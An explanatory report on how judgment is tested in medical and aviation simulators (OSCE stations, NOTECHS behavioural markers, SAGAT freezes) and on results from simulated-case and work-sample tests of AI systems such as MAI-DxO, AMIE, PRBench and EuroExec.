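Other studies suggest that some checklists work better than others. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, which covered 144 people on an emergency care course, the checklist had poor reliability. Its scores correlated only 0.19 with global ratings and had no significant correlation with a knowledge test. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* had better results with a checklist for heart ultrasound. The checklist and global ratings both separated levels of expertise among 45 physicians, and the checklist was more reliable. Examiners scored each item on a five-point scale instead of marking it done or not done, so they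 could record how well a physician did each step.

Examiners also differ from one another. *Variance due to the examination conditions and factors associated with success* found that exam conditions, including the examiner, explained up to 18% of the variation in scores within a session at Paris-Saclay medical school.

### Why one case is not enough

A candidate who does well at one station may do badly at the next. Medical educators call this case specificity. *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students*, a study from Korea, explains that some students have more knowledge or experience of some scenarios than of others. Medical schools respond by using many stations. *Reliability analysis of the objective structured clinical examination using generalizability theory* (Trejo-Mejía, Sánchez-Mendiola and colleagues, 2016) examines a final exam in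 Mexico City that had 18 stations.

People's performance varies between cases even on skills that sound general. *Assessing clinical communication skills in physicians* used a 13-item communication checklist at every station. Scores within each station were reliable, but a doctor's performance on the same item varied substantially between cases.

An objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) on hormonal emergencies gives an idea of the size of the effect. *Assessing the validity of an OSCE* reports on ten residents who took five stations, including one on thyroid storm, a life-threatening surge of thyroid hormone. Some were training in endocrinology and the others in general internal medicine. The table shows how the researchers split the variation in scores by source. Its last row is the variation that the other three rows don't explain.

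| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Difference between the two specialties | 59% |
| Differences between residents in the same specialty | 10% |
| Some stations being harder than others | 14% |
| Everything else, including a resident doing better at one station than another | 17% |

Suppose an examiner wants to compare two endocrinology residents. The first row is no help, because both have the same specialty, and a hard station is hard for both. That leaves 10 parts of lasting difference between people and 17 parts that change from station to station. The expected correlation between their scores at one station and at another is

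10 ÷ (10 + 17) = 0.37.

The examiner could learn little from one case about which resident is better. The figure is very rough because there were only ten residents. But the five stations all came from one narrow field, and scores would probably vary more between stations covering all of medicine.

The Korean study casts doubt on how much cases matter. Cases accounted for no more than about 2% of the variation in its exam, and the individual items within them accounted for most of it. The study suggests adding items to each case. But if the 2% measures how much harder some cases were than others, it isn't evidence about case specificity, which means that different students find different cases hard. Extra items about one patient also can't show how a student would treat another.

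### Flying a whole route

Airlines have long tested pilots on set manoeuvres that have a correct procedure, such as continuing a take-off after an engine fails. In line-oriented simulation, a crew instead flies a complete route in real time, with the usual paperwork and radio calls, and problems come up along the way. The instructor plays the air traffic controller and the cabin crew and does not step in.

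Suppose a generator fails soon after take-off. The rules allow the crew to continue, but fog is forming at the destination, and the nearest alternative airport has a short runway. The crew could turn back, divert early, or continue with a plan in case the fog thickens. A reasonable instructor could accept any of these. A crew that continued without asking about the fog might land safely and still have shown poor judgment.

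One way to score such a flight is to decide beforehand what a good crew would do at each planned event. *Developing a method for evaluating CRM skills* (O'Connor, Hörmann and colleagues, 2002) describes one such system, TARGETs, which researchers built for US military helicopter crews. For each event, the observer has a list of acceptable behaviours and marks each as present or absent. For the generator failure, the list might include asking for the latest weather.

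### Behavioural markers

TARGETs rates crews, but European regulators wanted a way to rate individual pilots that small airlines could also use. Airlines that already assessed such skills used fairly similar categories, such as teamwork and decision-making, but had no standard way of rating them. A survey published by Britain's aviation regulator, the UK CAA, found that airlines' methods ranged from checklists to ten-point scales.

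*Development of the NOTECHS (non-technical skills) system for assessing pilots' CRM skills* (Flin, Martin and colleagues, 2003) describes the system that four European research institutes produced. NOTECHS has four categories, divided into 15 elements. Each element has behavioural markers, which are examples of good and poor practice that an examiner can see or hear.

| Category | Elements | A marker of good practice | A marker of poor practice |
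|---|---|---|---|
| Co-operation | Team building, considering others, supporting others, solving conflicts | Helps other crew members in demanding situations | Competes with others |
| Leadership and managerial skills | Authority and assertiveness, standards, planning, workload | Takes command if the situation requires | Ignores signs of stress and fatigue |
| Situation awareness | Aircraft systems, external environment, time | Identifies possible future problems | Is surprised by outcomes of past events |
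| Decision-making | Diagnosis, generating options, assessing risk and choosing, reviewing the outcome | Checks outcome against plan | Does not ask crew for alternatives |

Examiners rate each category on a five-point scale from very poor to very good. They cannot observe what a pilot has noticed or considered, so they infer it from what the pilot says and does. If a captain discusses two alternative airports, the examiner can infer that the captain is comparing options. This works fairly well in a cockpit because airlines teach pilots to tell each other what they are thinking, but a quiet pilot who noticed everything could still get a poor rating.

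Examiners using NOTECHS also give pilots credit for generating options, which Klein's fire commanders seldom did. Flin and colleagues acknowledge that a pilot's chance to generate options depends on the time and information available, so a fair examiner would not expect a list of alternatives from a pilot with ten seconds to act.

Examiners can give a pilot a failing rating for non-technical skills only if the pilot's behaviour endangered the flight or could have done so. They should normally have seen the behaviour more than once, and they must explain the rating in writing.

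### Getting examiners to agree

Examiners learn to use NOTECHS by rating filmed flights and discussing the results. O'Connor and colleagues gave 105 instructors from 14 airlines about three hours of this training. The instructors then rated the captain and first officer in eight short scenes, which pilots had acted out in a Boeing 757 simulator.

Two groups of experienced training captains, one from British Airways and one from Lufthansa, had already supplied reference ratings. The groups gave different category ratings 46% of the time, but only 6% of the ratings fell on opposite sides of the line between acceptable and poor. They agreed on 13 of the 16 pass-or-fail verdicts. Where the groups differed, the researchers checked the script to see which behaviour the actors were meant to show.

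The instructors matched the reference verdicts about 84% of the time. They had little trouble judging a scene in which a captain has an engine fire 170 miles from London and flies on against the first officer's good advice. They had much more trouble with a scene in which a captain talks the first officer into landing with an illegally strong tailwind. The reference verdict for the first officer was a pass, but 46% of the instructors failed him. To judge that scene, an instructor has to decide how hard a junior pilot can push back without making things worse, which the markers do not specify.

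Most instructors also rated decision-making in three cases where the experts had found none to rate. Only 14–22% chose "not observed".

Flin and colleagues recommend at least two full days of training for examiners. The UK CAA calls NOTECHS "a validated method" in its current guidance, *GM6 ORO.FC.115 Crew resource management (CRM) training*. The filmed scenes support the narrower claim that, after a short course, instructors can use NOTECHS fairly consistently when the behaviour is clear.

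### Evidence-based training

Under the older system of checks, pilots faced much the same list of failures every time, and regulators had chosen many of these because of accidents in early jets. Many airlines are now moving to evidence-based training, which the International Civil Aviation Organization set out in a 2013 manual. Training designers use data from flights, accidents and earlier training to decide what crews should practise. Instructors then assess competencies, including situation awareness and decision-making, across varied scenarios. Pilots can rehearse their response to a failure they know is coming, so varied scenarios give instructors a better chance to see whether a pilot can work out what has gone wrong.

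### Stopping the simulation

Instead of inferring what a pilot has noticed, researchers can ask. Mica Endsley, an American engineer, devised the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) for this purpose. Situation awareness here has its aviation meaning, which is knowing what is going on around the aircraft. The simulator freezes without warning, the displays go blank, and the pilot answers questions at three levels:

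- **Perception:** What is your altitude?
- **Understanding:** Do you have enough fuel to reach the alternative airport?
- **Expectation:** Which aircraft will pass closest to you in the next two minutes?

The simulation then continues. The researcher can find the right answers to many of these questions in the simulator's records, and so needs a panel only for questions of interpretation.

In 2021 Endsley pooled studies comparing situations in which awareness should differ, such as flying with better and worse displays. SAGAT detected the expected difference in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. The second figure may be too high, since Endsley had a stake in the result and decided which studies qualified.

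A pilot who understands a situation does not necessarily perform well. Bakdash and colleagues pooled 678 results from 77 papers, covering ten measures of situation awareness, and found an average correlation with performance of only 0.26. The plausible range for a single result was −0.15 to 0.60. A more recent meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), describes the relationship as moderate. Poor measures may partly explain why the correlation is not higher, but a pilot can also understand a situation perfectly and then choose the wrong action or carry it out badly. Evaluators therefore need to score the pilot's actions as well as awareness.

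Freezing the simulator to question pilots also has drawbacks. Pilots who expect questions may start memorising their instruments, though researchers disagree about how much this matters. Pilots may also not remember a figure because they can read it off the display when they need it. A related technique, the Situation Present Assessment Method, leaves the displays on and times the answers, which gives pilots credit for knowing where to look. But the questions can distract them, because the flight continues while they answer.

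### Do simulator scores predict real work?

Much of the evidence for simulator tests comes from comparing people at different levels of training, which is weak support, as it was for script concordance tests. *What counts as validity evidence* (Cook, Zendejas and colleagues, 2013) lists the five kinds of evidence that the current standard calls for: the content of the test, how people respond to it, its internal structure, how its scores relate to other measures, and the consequences of using it. Anyone deciding whom to trust with patients will care most about how scores relate to later performance at work.

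*Objective Structured Clinical Examinations Provide Valid Clinical Skills Assessment in Emergency Medicine* compared 239 medical students' scores in a five-case OSCE with evaluations of their work on emergency department shifts. The correlation was 0.40, so the OSCE accounted for 16% of the variation in the evaluations. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 63% of students in the top half of the OSCE would also be in the top half of the shift evaluations, compared with 50% by chance.

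That is respectable for a test with five cases. However, the evaluations measured people's opinions of the students rather than patient outcomes. Both scores also came from the same course, so some teachers may have judged the same student twice.

The study of communication skills found no significant correlation between doctors' OSCE scores and ratings of their communication in practice. The ratings in practice, which included separate ratings from co-workers and patients, did correlate with each other. One possible reason is that doctors do their best for a few minutes in front of an examiner, whereas colleagues see how they usually behave. Situational judgment tests have the same problem when they ask what someone should do instead of what they would do.

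There is less evidence for pilots. After the filmed scenes, several airlines tried NOTECHS in real checks, and Flin and colleagues report that it was practical to use. The trials did not test whether pilots with better simulator ratings go on to fly more safely. Such a study would be hard to do because hardly any pilot in it would have a serious accident. Researchers would have to use a substitute measure, such as observers' ratings of ordinary flights.

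### What has to be realistic

A simulator's fidelity is how closely it resembles the real thing. Realistic equipment is expensive, and much of it may have nothing to do with judgment. A crew could make the decision about the fog at a desk, with a map, a fuel figure, weather reports on request and someone playing the controller. They would need a cockpit that tilts if the first sign of trouble were instead an unusual vibration.

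A simulator therefore needs to be realistic in the cues that experts use, which designers can identify with the critical decision method. The nurses Militello studied relied partly on a baby's colour, which a mannequin with plastic skin can't easily show. If an operator announces that the baby looks grey, the person being tested no longer has to notice it. A photograph would test that cue better, even though it is much less lifelike in every other way.

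The simulated patient or aircraft should also get worse at a realistic rate, respond to what the candidate does, and compete with other demands for attention. On the night ward, the doctor has to leave a half-finished admission to see the man, so a test that omits the admission makes the decision easier.

An ordinary day is the hardest thing to reproduce in a simulator. Candidates expect something to go wrong, so they are probably more alert than on their fortieth uneventful flight of the year. Designers can reduce this problem by including cases where nothing goes wrong. One of O'Connor and colleagues' eight scenes was a routine automatic approach in poor visibility, which both pilots handled well.

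### What a simulator test of AI could borrow

AI systems are already tested on simulated cases, and the designers of those tests could copy several features directly from medical and aviation simulators. The simulator should reveal a finding only when the system looks for it, and the situation should change whether or not the system acts. The test should include many different cases, since a system that does well on one may not do well on the next. Some cases should be uneventful, so that evaluators can count false alarms and unnecessary escalations. Human graders need to practice on the same recorded cases before they start grading, and they need to be allowed to answer "not observed".

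Some of these methods would work better on AI than on people. A person who repeats a case remembers it, so researchers struggle to separate case specificity from luck. An evaluator can run a model on the same case 20 times without the model remembering earlier runs. If the model always fails one case and always passes another, the difference lies in the cases, but if it passes each about half the time, the model is inconsistent.

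SAGAT would also be less intrusive with an AI model, because the evaluator could save the simulation and the model's state partway through a case, question a copy, and let the original continue without seeing the questions. The copy's answers would show whether the model had detected the falling blood pressure, and the original's next action would show whether it responded to it.

NOTECHS needs more changes because its examiners rely heavily on what pilots say. A language model can easily discuss risks and alternatives fluently, whatever it then does. Evaluators should give credit for mentioning the fog only if the model also asks for the weather, or changes its plan when the weather gets worse.

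## What happens when AI systems are tested in simulated cases?

Researchers test medical AI in simulated cases where the system starts with a few sentences about a patient and has to ask for everything else. In these tests, AI systems have named the right disease far more often than doctors have. They have done worse when evaluators scored how they began a case, or when members of the public had to relay the facts.

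### A hidden record and a gatekeeper

Designers usually build a simulated case from one that doctors have already solved. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) used 304 consecutive cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes difficult cases to teach doctors. The candidate, human or AI, reads an opening of two or three sentences and can then ask questions and order tests until it gives a final diagnosis.

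A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the whole case file and answers the candidate's requests. If the file described the man on the night ward, the gatekeeper would refuse a vague request for "blood work" but would give his pulse if the candidate requested it. It would report what a CT scan showed without interpreting the result.

Candidates often order tests that the real doctors didn't. At first the gatekeeper replied "Not Available" to these requests, so candidates could tell that the real doctors hadn't ordered the test. The researchers then had it invent a plausible result that fits the rest of the case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers, real and invented, flagged eight as possible problems and agreed that none had leaked the diagnosis. But results written to fit the diagnosis are probably misleading less often than real ones.

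Another model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or more counts as correct, meaning the patient's treatment would be largely the same as with the correct diagnosis. When physicians regraded a sample, they mostly agreed with the grading model (kappa was 0.70 for the AI system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors').

The test also scores the cost of reaching a diagnosis. Each round of questions counts as a $300 visit, and medical tests are priced from a large US health system's list. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. Microsoft's system asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, then confirmed the diagnosis with a test for toxic alcohols, at a total cost of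 $795.

Cost is a crude measure of how a system reaches a diagnosis. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't account for a test's risk and discomfort, or for the wait for results when a patient is acutely ill.

### Microsoft's simulated panel

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has one language model play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and the second picks the tests that would best distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to wasteful tests, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors.

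In the 2025 version of the study, o3 alone was right in 78.6% of cases and spent an average of $7,850 per case. One version of MAI-DxO built on the same model was right in 79.9% and spent about $2,400 per case. Their accuracy was nearly the same, so a test that scored only the answers would have missed the difference in spending.

*Science* published a larger study in October 2026 that added 325 emergency department admission records. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) gives the main scores, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds the score for doctors without reference materials.

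| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard published cases | 83.2% | 36.1% with reference materials, 22% without |
| 325 emergency admissions | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The doctors gained 14 points on the hard cases when they could look things up, so a good part of the gap between them and MAI-DxO comes from medical knowledge. A team of specialists would probably have closed more of it. The gap is smaller on the emergency cases, at 34 points instead of 47, but that is still a large lead on cases much closer to a hospital's daily work.

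Candidates in this test could not refer the patient. Nori and colleagues point out that a family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer would normally send the patient to an oncologist, who would order the advanced tests. The test counts that doctor as wrong unless they name the cancer. It therefore cannot measure escalation, and it compares MAI-DxO with generalists doing work they would usually hand over.

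The published cases also include no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system diagnoses disease in healthy people. The emergency records add more common illnesses, but people admitted to hospital are usually ill too.

### Emergency patients judged from their charts

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) used the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. OpenAI's o1 model and two attending physicians read each patient's record as it stood at three points and listed the likely diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing their source. The table shows how often each list contained the right diagnosis or something very close.

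| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model outscored the better physician by 12 points at triage, when the record was shortest, and by less than three at admission. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior researchers, said it "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department", Smithsonian Magazine reported.

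The records were messy, but a nurse had already looked at the patient and decided what to write down. The two physicians never saw the patient either, so they worked without much of what they normally rely on. Brodeur and colleagues list the sound of a patient's distress among the things their study leaves out. They also point out that emergency doctors often care less about the exact diagnosis than about who needs treatment first and who needs to be admitted.

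Another of their experiments tested decisions about what to do next. On five written cases, an earlier version, o1-preview, had a median score of 89%, compared with 34% for doctors with conventional resources and 41% for doctors who could use GPT-4. The doctors' answers came from a previous study. The difference is very large, and it is in the part of judgment that matters most for delegation. But if models' performance varies as much from case to case as people's does, five cases are too few to show how far the result extends.

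On a set of teaching cases, the model's median list included 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which was not significantly more than the lists from GPT-4, residents or attending physicians.

### Good at the end, weak at the start

A study in *JAMA Network Open* by Arya Rao and colleagues seems to contradict the emergency results. The researchers gave 21 models 29 published cases in stages, according to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release from the hospital group Mass General Brigham. The models first received the patient's age, sex and symptoms, then examination findings and laboratory results. With all the information, every model named the right disease more than 90% of the time. But every model also failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions a doctor should consider and test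 for.

Brodeur and colleagues mainly checked whether the list of possible diagnoses contained the patient's actual disease, while Rao and colleagues judged whether the list was appropriate. A list can include the right disease but leave out others that a careful doctor would want to rule out. For example, a model might list a leak, a blocked bowel and a wound infection for a man with abdominal pain after bowel surgery. If he has a leak, the list passes Brodeur's test, but it might fail Rao's because it omits a heart attack, which can also cause abdominal pain. The scorers in Rao's study were medical students, so some of the failures may have been marking errors, but this is unlikely to explain a failure rate of over 80% in all 21 models.

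The models in Rao's study also received the next set of findings regardless of what they had written. On a ward, a doctor who doesn't think of a leak may never order the scan that would reveal it. Microsoft's test includes this risk because the gatekeeper gives a test result only to a candidate who orders the test. o3 alone still solved nearly 80% of the cases, so a poor first list apparently doesn't stop a model from reaching the right answer if it can keep asking. A poor first list could still be dangerous if the patient has a condition missing from it and needs treatment within the hour.

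### Actors, then patients

Google has tested its medical AI system, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), in OSCE-style consultations with actors as patients. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, summarises three of these trials.

| Trial | Measure | AMIE | Primary care doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 159 text consultations (2025) | Right diagnosis listed first | 78% | 66% |
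| Text consultations with skin photos, heart tracings and documents (2026) | Right diagnosis in top three | 80% | 68% |
| 100 scenarios with several visits (2026) | Appropriate plan at first visit | 95% | 72% |

The doctors had to consult by text chat, which they were not used to and which hid the patient's face and voice, so some of AMIE's lead may come from the format. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* explains that in the trial with several visits, the scenarios reflected British clinical guidelines and AMIE had guidelines to consult. That trial partly measured how well AMIE followed written guidance, which is useful but requires less judgment than handling a case the guidelines don't fit.

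Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, moved testing of AMIE from actors to real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. One hundred adults with an urgent but non-emergency problem chatted with it up to five days before seeing a doctor or nurse practitioner. A physician watched every conversation and could stop it if there was a risk of harm, but never had to. In three conversations the physician added something: a question to rule out an emergency, advice on when to seek emergency care, and a correction after AMIE referred to a past operation as if it were still to come.

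Eight weeks later, three physicians used each patient's records to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close, for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, and had ranked it first for 55. Other physicians compared AMIE's plans with those of the patients' own clinicians without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value for money. The clinicians may have had information about the clinic and its patients that AMIE lacked.

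The clinicians compared with AMIE had usually been able to read its conversation and list of diagnoses before the appointment, so their conclusions may have been influenced by AMIE's. They had also examined the patient, which AMIE could not do. For 52 of the 98 patients, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, which often rested on the clinician's opinion. If AMIE influenced that opinion, AMIE's measured accuracy would be too high. AMIE was somewhat less accurate on the 46 cases with a confirming test, though its accuracy was still high.

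A simulated patient built from a chart can have the wrong reason for coming. Two people recruited for the study had to drop out during their conversations because they wanted to discuss something other than the problem on their chart. One was concerned about pregnancy and the other about mental health, and the study excluded both subjects.

The patients were also easier than average to interview in this way because they spoke English, had a computer and had booked for a single complaint. Google Research has since announced a randomised trial with the virtual-care company Included Health (*Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*). Unlike the Boston study, it will recruit patients from across the United States.

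### When the public describes the symptoms

AMIE leads the interview, but people who consult an ordinary chatbot must decide what to mention. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford studied this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine themselves in written medical scenarios. Each person had to say what might be wrong and what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

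When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

Some users left out important symptoms, and some did not follow the model's correct suggestions. The models could also be inconsistent. Two users who described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain received opposite advice about whether to seek emergency care.

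The researchers then had language models play the users. These simulated users identified a relevant condition about 61% of the time, far more often than real people. Their results also varied less and poorly predicted how the real conversations had gone. This matters because developers often test with simulated patients, which are cheap and available in any number. A model playing a patient follows the written scenario closely and will probably mention a symptom such as a stiff neck, while a frightened person may say only that they have a terrible headache.

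Companies have replaced all three chatbots with much better models, which may ask more questions when a description is incomplete. The finding about simulated users is likely to hold for longer because it depends partly on how people behave. Evaluators who want to use simulated patients should first check them against conversations with real patients.

The Oxford result looks very different from AMIE's 90% in the clinic. AMIE asked for any information it was missing, and the researchers scored its own list of up to seven conditions. The Oxford researchers scored the user's final conclusion, which could be wrong even when the model had answered well. A hospital that uses AI to prepare notes for a doctor should care more about the accuracy of the AI's list, while a company that sells medical advice to the public should care more about what users conclude.

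### Air traffic and air combat

Air traffic controllers already qualify in simulators, so AI agents can take almost the same test. In 2026, Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS (Britain's main air traffic control company), the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, published an assessment method based on the simulator course that trainee controllers must pass. Instructors who assess trainees also judge the AI, and they can mark down a plan that keeps the aircraft apart but leaves no room for error.

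Researchers at Delft University of Technology had earlier connected language models to BlueSky, an air traffic simulator. In *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning* (2024), Justas Andriuškevičius and Junzi Sun report that their best system resolved 119 of 120 conflicts, some involving four aircraft. The simulator can measure success by the distance between aircraft, without a panel of experts. But every scenario contained an imminent conflict, just as every patient in Microsoft's published cases had a disease. Controllers spend much of an ordinary shift checking traffic that turns out to be safe.

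A simulator can give an AI system information that a person would have to notice. In 2020, an AI pilot built by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights organised by DARPA. The program received exact data on its opponent's position throughout, whereas a human pilot has to keep the other aircraft in sight. The contest therefore could not show whether the program would have found its opponent without that data. AI pilots have since flown a modified F-16 against a crewed one in the air, so good results in a simulator can carry over to a real aircraft.

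### Cues that arrive as words

AI systems have done best in tests that give them accurate statements of fact and score the final diagnosis. Microsoft's gatekeeper improves on exam questions by making a system ask for each finding, but it replies in clinical language, so the system never has to work out what a patient means by "funny turns". The system also doesn't have to notice some important findings itself, because the case writer has put them in the opening sentences. One case begins with a man in Argentina who has a fever and failing lungs, and gives his hematocrit, the share of his blood made up of red cells, as 56.9%, which is unusually high. The writer had already picked that figure out of a long list of laboratory results.

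Doctors, like models, lose information when a case describes cues in words. Comparing an AI system with doctors who read the same text is fair in the sense that both have the same information. But the comparison underestimates how well doctors would do if they saw the patient, and it does not test whether the AI could have noticed what they would see.

Newer simulators close some of these gaps. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes a randomised study of AMIE with live video, covering 100 scenarios and 300 consultations. The system watches and listens to an actor playing the patient, and guides them through parts of a physical examination. Google reports that evaluators rated its history-taking, diagnoses and plans favourably, and that the actors preferred video to text. Video tests much more directly whether the system notices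 physical signs, though actors can imitate only some of them, such as a limp or breathlessness, and not others, such as skin turning grey.

Another simulator makes the system work inside a hospital's electronic records. According to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, Dyke Ferber and colleagues built it from 574 emergency cases covering eight diagnoses. On the 311 cases that doctors also attempted, the AI system was right 87.8% of the time and the doctors 78.1%. The system requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, and the doctors requested 38.3%. Requesting fewer procedures could mean that the doctors were efficient or that they were careless, and, as with OSCE checklists, counting actions doesn't show which. The researchers generated the patients' side of the conversation from discharge summaries, which doctors write after they know what was wrong.

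The medical tests still leave out most of the pressures of a working shift. Microsoft set no time limit in its 2025 study, and the doctors took about 12 minutes per case. They were not interrupted about other patients and could not ask a colleague, and their patients did not get worse while they thought. Interruptions and fatigue would probably hurt doctors more than AI systems, so adding them could widen the AI's lead. Letting doctors consult colleagues might narrow it, because a doctor who is unsure could ask someone who has examined the patient.

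Designers could add a senior doctor to a gatekeeper test without new technology. Calling the doctor would be a fourth action, priced like a scan. A system that called about every patient would run up a large bill, while one that never called would get no help with a case it could not solve.

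## What do tests built from real professional work show?

Some evaluators test AI systems on work samples, which are tasks taken from a job or closely modelled on it. They do this because much professional work has no single correct answer. Most simulated cases end in a diagnosis, which graders can compare with the patient's actual disease, but two good professionals might write a legal opinion or recommend a business plan differently. AI systems have improved very quickly on some work-sample tests and hardly at all on others.

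Professionals usually supply the tasks from cases they have handled. Evaluators can then grade the answers in several ways:

- check each answer against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria
- have experts compare answers without knowing who or what wrote them
- have experts estimate the harm that could follow from the advice, including harm from steps it left out

### Grading a memo

Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, collected 413 business decisions from 47 professionals with European experience. They published one task with an AI model's answer and two experts' grades. In the task, the head of a German grocery chain needs a one-page memo for the supervisory board. The chain's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA) are €720 million, or 6% of its €12 billion revenue. The board wants to raise that share to 7% and increase revenue by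 20% within five years. The chain's debt is 3.5 times its EBITDA and must not exceed four times. It could open 300 stores in northern Italy for €1.45 billion, form a joint venture with an Italian supermarket, or invest mainly in its German stores and test 40 leased stores in Italy.

The model recommended the German plan. It calculated that the chain could borrow only another €360 million before reaching the debt limit, which was not enough to pay for the 300 stores. Applying the limit shows good situational judgment, because it eliminates one of the options but takes up only half a sentence in a long question.

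The task writer's checklist of eight requirements doesn't mention the debt limit. The model could get credit for noticing the limit only under the first requirement, which asks for one or two reasons for rejecting the other options but doesn't specify which reasons. The checklist did catch real omissions, since the memo doesn't estimate what the Italian stores would earn or discuss the political risk of cutting jobs. One expert gave the memo 2 out of 8 and the other gave it 1.5.

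The same experts rated five general qualities from 1 to 5.

| Quality | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the field | 5 | 3 |
| Reasoning | 2 | 1 |
| Practicality of the plan | 5 | 2 |
| Communication | 5 | 2 |
| Fit with local rules and customs | 4 | 1 |
| Average | 4.2 | 1.8 |

Both experts disliked the reasoning, but their numerical ratings don't show why. They may have noticed that the memo dismisses the joint venture as too small without mentioning that the Italian partner has €2.1 billion in revenue. The board wants €2.4 billion in growth, so an executive would at least ask how much of the partner's revenue the chain could count towards that target. With a general rating, experts can penalise a gap like this even if it isn't on the checklist.

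A blind comparison with other memos could also reflect qualities that nobody had listed. But it would show only which memo the experts preferred, not whether that memo was good.

Arnal and colleagues did not grade harm, but doing so would separate serious mistakes from minor ones. Recommending the 300 stores could have put the chain in breach of its debt limit. Leaving out a year-by-year breakdown of spending, which the checklist also requires, would probably just mean another board meeting. The two mistakes could carry the same penalty on a checklist that gives every requirement equal weight.

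### A rubric contains only what its author could state

The author left out the debt limit even though it was easy to put into words. Other parts of judgment are harder to describe. Militello's nurses relied partly on the "look of the baby", and a fire commander recognised a dangerous roof because it felt spongy. Rubric authors also have trouble putting such cues into words, and they usually have no interviewer to draw them out. A high rubric score therefore shows that an answer covers what the author managed to list, which limits the test's construct validity as a measure of judgment.

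In EuroExec, two experts grading the same answer agreed more on the checklist (a correlation of 0.52) than on the general ratings (0.29). The lower agreement on the general ratings may partly reflect carelessness or personal taste. It may also mean that each expert was responding to something real that wasn't on the checklist. The scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

One way round the problem is to have experts rate possible answers instead of writing criteria from scratch. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked eight language models for good and bad ways to handle each of 100 medical cases. After merging duplicates, they had 4,249 possible actions, and three physicians rated every one. A specialist might not think to write "do not repeat this drug" in a rubric but would immediately see that repeating it is dangerous, much as Polanyi's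 police witness could pick out the right nose from a set of drawings. The method still misses any good action that none of the eight models suggested.

### Lawyers and financiers write the questions

For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals in law and finance wrote 1,100 tasks based on their own work and on questions from clients. Each task has 10 to 30 criteria, weighted from −10 to +10. Negative weights penalise faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code, so the test can detect some poor judgment about relevance that a list of required points would miss. Other experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria, which is good evidence that the criteria are sound but doesn't show that they are complete.

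When PRBench came out in November 2025, the best scores were 51 out of 100 in finance and 50 in law. On the harder half of the tasks, the best scores were 39 and 37, respectively. By December 2026, a model called Muse Spark 1.3 had the best law score on Scale AI's public leaderboard, *PRBench Legal*, with 61.2.

Further down the leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.0 and GPT-6.2 Astra 43.1, both below GPT-5 Pro, a much older model, at 49.9. OpenAI's flagship is unlikely to have become worse at legal reasoning in a year. The newer models' answers may cover fewer of the listed points, or the grader, an older OpenAI model called o4-mini, may grade them incorrectly. Length alone is unlikely to explain the lower scores, since Akyürek and colleagues found that models with similar finance scores differed widely in how much they wrote. Whatever the cause, a ranking like this is a poor guide to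 which system a law firm should trust.

### Executives against AI models

EuroExec counts a task as solved if an answer averages at least 3 out of 5 on the general ratings and meets at least 60% of the checklist. Claude Fable 5, the best of six models, solved 56.9% of the tasks. For 33 tasks, the author also wrote an answer, which other experts graded without knowing that a person had written it. The table compares the percentage of tasks solved.

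| Source of answer | All 413 tasks | The 33 tasks with expert answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | – | 92.4 |
| Fable 5 | 56.9 | 39.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3 | 33.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 34.1 | 21.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9 | 24.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1 | 12.1 |
| Mistral Large | 18.4 | 13.6 |

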